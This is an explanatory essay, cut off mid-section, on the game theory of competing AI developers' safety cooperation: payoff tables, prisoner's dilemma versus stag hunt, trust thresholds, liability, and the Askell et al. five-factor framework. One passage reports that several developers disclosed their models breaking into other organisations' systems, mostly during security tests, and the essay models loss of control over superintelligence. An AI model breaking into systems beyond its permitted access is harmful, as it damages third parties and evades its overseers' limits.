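# How to find what would make competing AI developers cooperate on safety

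## What cooperation on safety means when developers are racing

AI developers cooperate on safety when, while competing to build advanced systems, each maintains an acceptable level of safety work and expects the others to do the same. The arrangement can be formal or tacit. Economists have long studied industries in which competition leaves every firm with a lower standard than it would prefer, and a smaller literature applies the same reasoning to AI. Researchers in this area want to find what a company, a government or some other body could change so that careful development is no longer a competitive disadvantage.

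A developer has finished training a model, and a rival's model is nearly ready. The developer can spend three more months testing or release now. The tests may turn up a serious fault or nothing at all, and customers may sign with the rival in the meantime.

Companies do face this choice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

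### The terms, with some invented numbers

A race is a contest in which developers gain more by reaching a capability before their rivals, whether or not the contest has a set end point. A developer cooperates if it keeps up an agreed or acceptable level of safety effort while still competing in other respects, and it defects if it drops below that level to move faster. Its payoff is the value it expects from an outcome, given its own beliefs and aims, which need not be only financial. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out this way of looking at AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They mostly treated companies as if profit were their only concern. They did not believe this but meant it as a worst case, and they warned that treating companies this way can make it come true.

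Now suppose that two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If they release together, each takes half. If one releases three months ahead, it takes 70 and leaves 30. A model that skips the extra tests does harm worth 25 on average: 15 of that falls on its developer, in lost customers and lawsuits, and 10 falls on strangers. (To keep things simple, the tests cost nothing but time and catch every fault.)

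If both developers test, each expects 50. If A skips the tests while B runs them, A expects 55, which is 70 less 15 for accidents, and B expects 30. B can work this out too. If B also skips the tests, they split the market and each loses 15 to its own accidents. Each then expects 35, which is 15 less than if both had tested.

Racing developers face a collective action problem. All would be better off if they cooperated on safety, but each expects to gain by defecting. Askell and colleagues describe the result for a whole industry. One company cuts safety work to move up the ranking, the others cut theirs to keep their places, and they all end up roughly where they started, with riskier products. In the extreme case, companies keep cutting safety work until there is little value in winning.

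In the invented market, a developer gains by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. The definition requires only that each developer gains by defecting given what it expects the other to do. The term therefore covers more than one type of game, and the remedies differ between them.

Not every collective action problem needs solving. In a price war, for example, all the sellers would earn more if none of them cut prices, but buyers benefit from the lower prices. The case for helping AI developers solve their collective action problem therefore depends on the harm it does to other people as well as on the developers' lost profit.

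Safety effort also comes in degrees, so developers don't simply choose between cooperating and defecting. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can defect without meaning to, by failing to foresee the consequences of investing too little in safety. What counts as "acceptable" is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes regular judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Two honest companies could make those calls differently, and each could think the other had defected.

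### What cooperation does not require

Developers who cooperate on safety still compete over price, features, staff and research, just as two car makers that both fit working brakes are still rivals. According to OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the Askell paper, developers cooperate by taking appropriate precautions, and they are more likely to do so when they are confident that competitors will too.

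Merging goes much further than cooperation in the sense used here, which leaves developers as separate firms with separate products. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI (roughly, AI with general human-level ability) before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Askell and colleagues rightly cite this promise as a response to the dangers of racing, but keeping it would end the competition between those two developers.

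An agreement to stop training new models would remove the race for as long as it held, whereas an agreement to run certain tests before release would constrain the race without ending it. Pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, lies between the two. Amodei distinguished pacing from halting in an essay of 30 November 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing that the industry should slow down. The distinction can be useful even to those who reject his view of a halt, because a measure that could make developers meet a testing standard may be far too weak to make them stop training.

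### Why older industries keep their standards up

Most companies that sell dangerous products do not compete by cutting back on safety. Customers who can judge safety pay less for a risky product or refuse to buy it. A company whose product injures people damages its reputation and may lose lawsuits. Regulators can fine the company or keep the product off the market.

Drug makers are the usual comparison, since they too gain a lot from getting to market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their restraint is that regulation, liability and customers together make them bear the cost of their own failures, which raises the "bottom" in a race to the bottom to a level most people accept. Askell and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they allow that some unidentified factor may be at work, possibly one that would protect AI as well.

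If courts in the invented market made each developer pay for all the harm it does, the charge would rise from 15 to 25. When its rival tests, a developer would then get 45 by skipping the tests and 50 by running them. When its rival skips, it would get 25 by skipping and 30 by testing. Each developer would do better by testing whatever its rival did, so the problem would be solved without an agreement between them. The change in liability is a lever, meaning something a company, government or other body can change that makes cooperation more likely.

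Askell and colleagues thought that customers, courts and regulators were weaker safeguards for AI than for other products, largely because they lack information. A buyer cannot inspect a complex model for safety any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software, and waiting to see which products fail is risky when a failure may be irreversible. Developers themselves struggle to predict how their systems will behave, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it would have to pay for every accident. A regulator that has the same difficulty may set rules that are too strict or too lax.

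Unsafe products can also harm people who didn't buy them. When a court buys software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, its errors harm the defendants rather than the court. Askell and colleagues also give the example of facial recognition. Safeguards against its misuse cost money, which a company may not earn back if no one can hold it liable for the misuse. Microsoft responded by asking for regulation that would require such safeguards, as one would expect from a company willing to meet a higher standard if its competitors had to meet it too.

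Liability is also limited to what a company and its insurers can pay. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so it has little financial reason to guard against the very worst outcomes. Regulation could make up for this, but it needs officials who understand the technology in detail. Companies can also move to another country to avoid it, and AI systems change faster than the rules.

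### What had changed by late 2026

The rules have changed most since 2019, when there was little law aimed at AI. By 2026 California had SB 53 and New York had the RAISE Act. Amodei has cited both as early templates, according to Quartz. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that several leading developers had also signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves.

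It is unclear whether any of this is fast or firm enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that by November he was arguing that voluntary commitments were insufficient and that the industry needed enforceable standards.

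Harm to third parties, previously only predicted, has now been documented. KTVU reports that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, in most cases during security tests. It is not yet clear how much of the cost the developers will bear.

Little seems to have improved where losses are too large to pay for. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies about to sell shares list every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show how likely such an incident is, but it does support the 2019 argument about the ceiling on liability.

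Information has improved in places. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public did. But The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes an admission in the same prospectus that new capabilities may be discovered only after release. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie judged in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI still lacked the mechanisms that stabilize the drug industry. They take much of that argument from Askell and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

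### How much being first is worth

All of this assumes that being first is worth a lot. Suppose that in the invented market, 15 of the harm still falls on the developer, but the early release wins 60 instead of 70. If the rival tests, a developer gets 45 by skipping the tests and 50 by running them. If the rival doesn't test, it gets 35 by skipping and 40 by testing. Neither developer has a reason to skip the tests, so a modest cut in the value of a head start has the same effect as the change in liability.

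There are good reasons to think a head start is valuable. The first company can keep its methods secret or patent them, and its customers may find it costly to switch later. It can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. The advantage would be far greater if progress came in a sudden leap that left the next-best system years behind. Askell and colleagues argue that customers and courts would then have little influence, because the leader could profit from its position before they could react.

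But followers can learn from the leader's research without paying for it, see what customers want and what regulators will tolerate, and have less money sunk in the wrong equipment. According to business research cited by Askell and colleagues, these late-mover advantages often outweigh the benefits of going first. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be true of AI, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

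The 2026 market gives some support to both sides. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This suggests new models matter enormously, although some of that revenue must come from existing customers moving to the latest version rather than from customers won from rivals. The article also reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If that figure holds, a leading developer that spends three months on extra tests still comes to market about one month ahead of the free alternatives. The delay is expensive, but a rival's earlier release does not shut the developer out for good, so the evidence fits a moderate advantage better than a contest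 in which the winner takes everything.

A race may also have no end. Askell and colleagues think this is quite possible for AI, with companies continually trying to stay ahead of one another. Their argument still holds if being ahead is beneficial, several companies are in contention and no leader has become entrenched. Drawing on economic work on such races, they add that a company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Rivals in an endless race also have more reason to keep their word, since they will deal with each other again.

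A developer's conduct depends heavily on how much it believes a lead is worth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A company that believes this will place a high value on a lead of even a few months, whatever its sales figures show. If the belief is mistaken, correcting it is one way to encourage cooperation. But such beliefs don't fully determine what a company does. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, yet about a month later the company delayed training its next model by six weeks.

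### The questions to answer, in order

Someone looking for a way to get competing developers to cooperate on safety has to work through the following questions in order, because a mistake about the first can make sound answers to the others useless.

1. Which game are the developers in? Does each gain by cutting safety whatever its rival does, or only if it expects the rival to cut too?
2. Which payoff or belief would the proposed change alter, and for which developer?
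3. Would the change make the race safer, or could it make developers hurry more?
4. Will the developers deal with each other for long enough, and see each other's conduct soon enough, for a promise to hold?
5. Which penalties, rewards or shared gains would make keeping the promise worthwhile?
6. Does competition law allow the agreement?
7. Has anyone tested the measure, and on whom?

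## Working out which game the developers are in

An inspector who could prove to each developer that its rival was careful would end a race caused by distrust, but would achieve nothing if each developer gained by cutting corners whatever its rival did. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to tell these cases apart.

### Reading a payoff table

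Developers A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect, so there are four possible outcomes. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | a, a | b, c |
| A defects | c, b | d, d |

A developer gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If B cooperates, A's best reply depends on whether *a* or *c* is larger (left-hand column). If B defects, it depends on whether *b* or *d* is larger (right-hand column). B faces the same comparisons because the payoffs are symmetric. An outcome is an equilibrium when each developer's choice is the best reply to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

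The two comparisons correspond to two motives for defecting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls c − a "greed", the gain from exploiting a careful rival, and d − b "fear", the gain from protecting oneself against a careless rival. Each motive is present when its value is positive.

### Four games with invented numbers

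| Game | a | b | c | d | Best reply if the rival cooperates | Best reply if the rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Deadlock | 4 | 0 | 8 | 6 | Defect | Defect |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested bank robbers, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The developers here face the same problem. Defecting gets a developer 8 instead of 6 if the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if the other defects, so both defect and get 3 when they could have had 6.

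Trust doesn't help in a single round of this game, since a developer that is certain its rival will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting. An intervention has to change a payoff. A fine of more than 2 for defecting would bring c below a, and a fine of more than 3 would make cooperating the best reply to whatever the rival does, which game theorists call harmony. The market with the three-month tests was a prisoner's dilemma, and full liability turned it into harmony. Rivals who meet repeatedly can also punish each other for defecting, so W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a text for students of international relations, overstates the case when it claims that only taxes imposed by a state with authority solve the dilemma. Its claim shows how quickly diagnosing a prisoner's dilemma leads people to a single remedy.

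Cutting c from 8 to 5 produces a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each developer now does best by matching what the other does, so the game has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Both developers prefer the first, but a developer that cooperates alone gets nothing, so each needs to be confident that the other will cooperate. The measures to look for are those that raise this confidence, such as inspections, shared test results or a common starting date for a new standard.

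In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a developer gives way if it is sure its rival won't. Each therefore has an incentive to commit first, perhaps by announcing a release date it cannot withdraw. Reassurance can do harm because, with these numbers, a developer defects whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. Useful measures include a rule about who gives way, payment for the one that does, and limits on irrevocable commitments. Cutting c below 6 would also work, and here it would turn the game directly into harmony.

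Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside, because each developer defects whatever the other does. But the developers get a payoff of 6 from defecting together and only 4 from cooperating, so neither wants an agreement, and Askell and colleagues would not call this a collective action problem. Outsiders want more safety, and a government can impose it on their behalf or try to change the developers' beliefs, but inviting the developers to negotiate is unlikely to do much.

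### How beliefs about danger change the game

The payoffs in the table are expected values, so they depend on what a developer believes. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose a developer believes there is a chance x that any defection, by one developer or both, ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Defecting alone is then worth 8(1 − x) and defecting together is worth 3(1 − x). Mutual cooperation is still worth 6, and cooperating alone 0.

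| x | c | d | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.10 | 7.2 | 2.7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2.25 | Turning point |
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 1.8 | Stag hunt |

Above x = 0.25, a developer no longer gains by exploiting a careful rival. It still prefers to defect against a defector, because d stays above zero unless disaster is certain.

In these numbers, being beaten is as bad as the disaster, since both are worth 0. For someone who thinks a disaster would be much worse, say −10, c would be 8 − 18x, and the game would become a stag hunt once x passed about 0.11. Adding a chance x of the original disaster, worth 0, also turns the deadlock in the table into a prisoner's dilemma when x is above one third and a stag hunt when x is above one half. Credible evidence of danger can therefore change the game by itself, and it may have to come before any negotiation.

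### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Those who think it is usually argue that if one side stops, the other won't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as an example. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task), the institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to build it, with investments of over $53 billion. It concluded that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

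That may well be right, but it shows only that d is greater than b, which is also true of the stag hunt. For the race to be a prisoner's dilemma, c must also be greater than a, which means a developer would prefer racing even if it knew its rival had stopped. A 2026 argument with five premises is meant to show that this second condition fails.

1. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0.
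2. The first superintelligence settles the matter, because it can defeat or block any later one.
3. Whoever builds it loses control with probability x, and both sides then suffer a loss of H.
4. Otherwise the builder gains V and its rival loses V.
5. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

Racing alone is worth (1 − x)V − xH, and holding back alone is worth −(1 − x)V − xH. If both race, the possible gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, which leaves −xH. Racing is therefore always the better response to a rival that races. Against a rival that holds back, racing is better only if (1 − x)V is greater than xH, which means x is below V/(V + H). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

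This turning point does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does raise the trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which cooperating is worth more than defecting, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what the developers are racing to build. For next spring's model, H may be small compared with the sales at stake, which would put the turning point at a value of x close to 100 per cent. Two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over their next release and in a stag hunt over superintelligence. The result also depends on the second premise. If the loser's system could also be built and run out of control, with the same chance x, a second racer would add to the danger. With H nine times V, the game would then become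 a stag hunt when x reaches 10 per cent and harmony when it reaches about 11 per cent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the assumptions behind the case for racing. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. But an advantage that large would have to arrive suddenly and overcome nuclear deterrence, and a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The state that built the system would also be in danger if it lost control of it, and even if it kept control, a few people would gain enormous power at home. The paper concludes that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. It calls this a trust dilemma, another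 name for the stag hunt, and recommends verification to make cooperation possible. This is a strong reply to anyone who believes in a decisive advantage, but it applies much less to a company that simply wants to sell more software.

Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, let the two sides differ in strength. Each state can race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which is safe but makes it less likely to win. They derive a threshold for pausing. Let K be the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and r the chance that the rival would win if both chose the same policy. Let w be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, s the safety level of a racer (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. With B = (1 − s)/σ, a state pauses in reply to a pause if

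K ≥ [w/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1

and it pauses even in reply to racing if

K ≥ [sw/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × r − 1.

When two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (w = 1, σ = 0.1), both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

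If one state has a lead that would win it the race 88 per cent of the time when both choose the same policy, that state pauses whatever its rival does once K passes about 1.4. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until K reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome between those values Subversion. A symmetrical table cannot show this game. Measures to change the outcome have to act on the follower, because the leader already pauses and reassuring it would be wasted effort.

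Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it about a moratorium. When both states "pause", one of them still goes on to win safely and collect the prize, so the result supports slow and careful development more directly than it supports a ban. The 15 per cent is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but think it is growing because the perceived danger is rising. Most of their evidence for this is open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes from 2023 and 2024, which show growing concern but not that any government now rates the danger above the prize.

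*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, starts with the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other. Adding destabilizing weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Much of the dispute over whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore about how dangerous the technology is and how much the players care.

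### Rivals who see the danger differently

So far both players have had the same x, but suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 0.4 and B puts it at 0.1. A is willing to cooperate if B does. B expects 7.2 from defecting alone and 6 from mutual cooperation, so it defects whatever A does. If A knows this, it will defect too, because it expects 1.8 from defecting and 0 from cooperating alone. One confident developer is therefore enough to cause a race that the other considers reckless. Inspections won't help, because A already knows what B will do. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective number that both sides share, and list differing beliefs as future work.

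Each developer may also think itself safer than its rival. If each thinks that its own haste carries a 10 per cent risk and its rival's a 40 per cent risk, each values defecting alone at 7.2. Both will then race, each believing that it is protecting the world from the other. Pooling test results could correct this if each company accepts evidence about its own models.

Some people also value winning for its own sake. They may want to be the ones who made the discovery, or hope that an early success will cure diseases in their own lifetime. A developer that puts c at 12 instead of 8 for such reasons still gains by defecting until x passes 0.5. In some formal models, firms race even when they expect to lose money. Such preferences are the hardest objection to the stag hunt reading to answer, because no evidence about danger shows that they are mistaken. Offsetting them requires making defection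 less rewarding.

### When talk of a race helps to start one

Developers learn about their rivals partly from what politicians, investors and the rivals themselves say. In the earlier stag hunt, c is 5. A speech that convinces A that the first company will own the market may raise A's estimate of c to 8, which puts A in a prisoner's dilemma. Another speech may convince A only that B will never hold back. A then defects even though no payoff has changed. When B sees A hurrying, it hurries too, which makes the speech seem correct to observers.

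Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, therefore separate the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers they discuss include corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and they look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. They acknowledge that talk of a race reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing national goals. Better language would not end that competition. They also don't measure how much such talk has changed anyone's conduct, so its effect is plausible but of unknown size.

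There is more evidence about who spreads the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not an independent check on the 2018 argument. The claim could be true even though the companies benefit from it, but their interest is a good reason to ask for evidence of what rivals are doing before accepting that restraint is hopeless.

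### Problems that don't fit in a two-by-two table

A payoff table leaves out what the developers are trying to provide and how many of them have to contribute. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) also classify problems by these features. They first distinguish problems where individual and collective interests converge, as when companies want a common technical platform, from those where they diverge, as in a hostile race. They add that a race is not always dangerous and might bring useful AI sooner.

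They then look at the goods involved. As de Neufville explains, a good is excludable if its provider can restrict who benefits, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. Interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous, like a testing service for paying members. A published safety technique is not rivalrous, but nobody can be stopped from using it, so each developer may wait for another to pay for the research. Expert staff are rivalrous, because a researcher who joins one developer cannot work for the others.

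It also matters whether one actor can solve the problem alone. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes public goods that depend on the single best effort, such as asteroid defence, from those that depend on the weakest effort or on everyone's restraint. One well-funded developer could discover a safety technique for the whole industry. But if any one company could cause a disaster by releasing a dangerous model, an agreement that covers four developers out of five may achieve very little.

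De Neufville and Baum divide solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organization by communities, and doubt that any one of them would suit every problem. Their scheme is most useful for checking what the table has left out. It does not supply the payoffs needed to tell whether a particular pair of developers is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

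Developers' requests for regulation are poor evidence of which game they are in. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer would like a rule that binds everyone, because it gets 6 when everyone cooperates and 3 when everyone defects. Microsoft's request for regulation of facial recognition therefore fits either game. How a developer behaves is better evidence, especially when it can see that its rivals are complying and nobody would punish it for defecting.

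If a government mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, some developers will defect even after better inspections confirm that everyone is complying. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Officials who assume a prisoner's dilemma may give up on an agreement because they cannot enforce it, although the developers would have kept it once they could see each other's work. The race then continues, and the officials take this as proof that they were right. A small, reversible trial can expose the error. If developers keep to a minor testing standard as long as they can see their rivals doing so, distrust was probably a large part of the problem. They might still defect from a costly standard, since the gain from defecting may be far greater.

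One sign that developers are playing chicken is that reassurance makes their conduct worse. When one company promises to be careful, its rival speeds up because it expects the promise to hold. In a deadlock, all the developers sign and keep agreements that change nothing, because they have bargained the standard down to what they were already doing.

Developers in the same industry may also be playing different games. If a safety standard fails, it is worth finding out which developer broke it first, and whether it doubted that its rivals would comply or that the danger was real.

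## Sorting levers by the payoff they change: the five-factor framework

In a two-by-two table, a developer deciding whether to cooperate weighs only five quantities: the four payoffs and the chance that its rival will cooperate. Any lever must change at least one of them. Askell and colleagues attach a factor to each quantity, then propose four strategies and say which factors each should improve.

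### The five factors

The table below uses the same letters as before, with p for trust, the probability a developer gives to its rival cooperating.

| Factor | Quantity | Change that favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the rival cooperates | Up |
| Shared upside | a, the payoff when both cooperate | Up |
| Low exposure | b, the payoff from cooperating alone | Up |
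| Low advantage | c, the payoff from defecting alone | Down |
| Shared downside | d, the payoff when both defect | Down |

One footnote in the paper appears to swap b and c, which would mean that developers cooperate more readily the more they gain by exploiting each other. The letters used here match the paper's payoff table and list of factors.

OpenAI's summary of the paper gives examples from other industries. A company that makes USB connectors has little advantage to gain by departing from the standard, because its product wouldn't fit most devices. The European Union required electronics manufacturers to stop using lead solder before they could sell there. Manufacturers that switched had little exposure to competitors that didn't, because those competitors were shut out of that market. The rule also reduced the advantage of not switching, since a manufacturer that kept using lead lost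 its European sales. The example of shared downside is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the American nuclear industry created and paid for a body to inspect its own plants.

Long before the debate about AI, Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the same five ways to make cooperation more likely between states that fear each other. Askell and colleagues do not cite him, which supports the complaint in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that writing on AI makes poor use of the wider social science on such problems. The match does little to confirm the framework, because anyone who lists the numbers in the table will arrive at the same five factors. But political scientists had been working on these levers for decades, and Jervis noticed side effects that the AI paper leaves out.

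### Deriving the trust threshold

A developer that cooperates gets a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets c with probability p and d with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is worth more when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

which rearranges to

p(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − d) > 0.

The first bracket is what the developer gains by cooperating if its rival cooperates, and the second is what it gains by cooperating if its rival defects. The developer cooperates if both are positive and defects if both are negative, however much or little it trusts its rival.

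In a stag hunt, a − c is positive and b − d is negative, so the choice depends on p. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p > (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)].

In chicken, the signs are reversed, so the developer cooperates only if p is below (b − d) / [(b − d) + (c − a)].

### Lowering the threshold step by step

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier has a = 6, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 3. The left side of the rule comes to p − 3, which is still −2 when the developer is certain its rival will cooperate. Now suppose someone changes the payoffs one at a time, for both developers, and keeps each change when making the next.

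| Change | a | b | c | d | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 | No level is enough |
| Cut the advantage | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Reduce exposure | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Make mutual defection worse | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Make mutual cooperation better | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.20 |

The other changes matter only if the advantage, c, is also cut. If b alone rises to 2, d alone falls to 2.5, or a alone rises to 7, the developer still defects at every level of trust. Raising a by more than 2 could replace the cut in c, since either would make a greater than c.

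A big enough change to exposure alone backfires, because it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. Suppose that a compensation fund raised b to 4, so that a developer that kept testing while its rival skipped the tests ended up better off than if it had skipped them too. The rule becomes 1 − 3p > 0, so the developer cooperates only if it thinks its rival has less than a one in three chance of cooperating.

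### What trust can do

Going from no trust to complete trust changes the value of cooperating by a + d − b − c. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the change is 1, so a developer that cooperates loses 2 with complete trust instead of 3 with none. In the market with the three-month tests, the change is zero because testing lowers a developer's payoff by 5 whatever its rival does.

The figure is −4 in the earlier game of chicken, which is why reassurance does harm there. Askell and colleagues make an exception for such games, which they call anti-coordination games. The exception should also cover any prisoner's dilemma where the gain from exploiting a careful rival is larger than the loss from being exploited, because more trust makes defecting more attractive there too. This makes no difference while the developer would defect anyway, but it can once someone offers a reward for cooperating.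 With a = 6, b = 2, c = 9 and d = 3, a reward of 2 turns the game into chicken, and the developer cooperates only if p is below one half.

Trust also depends on the payoffs, because a developer with less to gain by defecting is easier to trust. If two developers in the stag hunt with the threshold of 0.75 each put the chance that the other will cooperate at 0.7, both defect. If a penalty then reduces c from 5 to 4, the threshold drops to 0.6 and both cooperate. Each sees the other cooperate and trusts it more next time. The process can also reverse after a single broken promise, or after an honest mistake that looks like one. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, so that one misread signal doesn't end an agreement that both sides want to keep.

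In the five-factor framework, exposure can be low either because the developer would lose little by cooperating alone or because it thinks that outcome unlikely. This needlessly mixes the size of the loss with its likelihood, which p already covers. Anyone who also reduces b to reflect that likelihood will count distrust twice.

### A disaster that every developer pays for

An accident at one AI company could hurt its competitors too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a catastrophe could cause the whole industry to shrink or collapse and bring on a new "AI winter", a long period in which the public and investors turn away from the technology. This risk changes three payoffs, although it looks like a clear case of shared downside.

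Suppose that, in the original prisoner's dilemma, each developer that skips its tests adds 2.5 to the expected losses of both companies. Mutual cooperation is still worth 6. Defecting alone falls from 8 to 5.5, cooperating alone falls from 0 to −2.5, and mutual defection falls from 3 to −2. The game now has a trust threshold of 0.5, whereas the original had none. Cooperation is easier even though the careful developer is more exposed, because the payoff from defecting has fallen by more than the payoff from cooperating.

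Each developer still counts only the 2.5 it loses through its own carelessness and ignores the 2.5 its rival loses as a result. The insurance paper calls this a free-rider problem. It suggests that making the industry collectively liable for any losses that remain after a catastrophe would make the problem more explicit. It says companies are unlikely to solve the problem on their own, because they would have to build trust with competitors, make credible commitments and stay within competition law.

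The nuclear example supports this caution. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally regard the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, set up after the Three Mile Island accident, as more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions, which would mean that fear of another accident was not enough by itself.

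### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues call their four strategies "robustly desirable", meaning that each would substantially improve at least one factor and be unlikely to do much harm to the others.

| Strategy | Factors the paper says it improves |
|---|---|
| Promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation | All five |
| Collaborate on shared research and engineering problems | All five |
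| Open more of AI development to oversight | Trust, exposure and advantage; also shared downside if done gradually |
| Reward high safety standards and penalize low ones | All five |

If nearly every strategy improves nearly every factor, the factors can't help anyone choose between strategies. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The paper says that gradual openness increases confidence in others cooperating and lists this under shared downside, although it defines such confidence as trust. It also lists joint research under shared downside because companies would know more about who is working on what, but knowing what a rival is working on doesn't make mutual defection worse.

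#### Accurate beliefs

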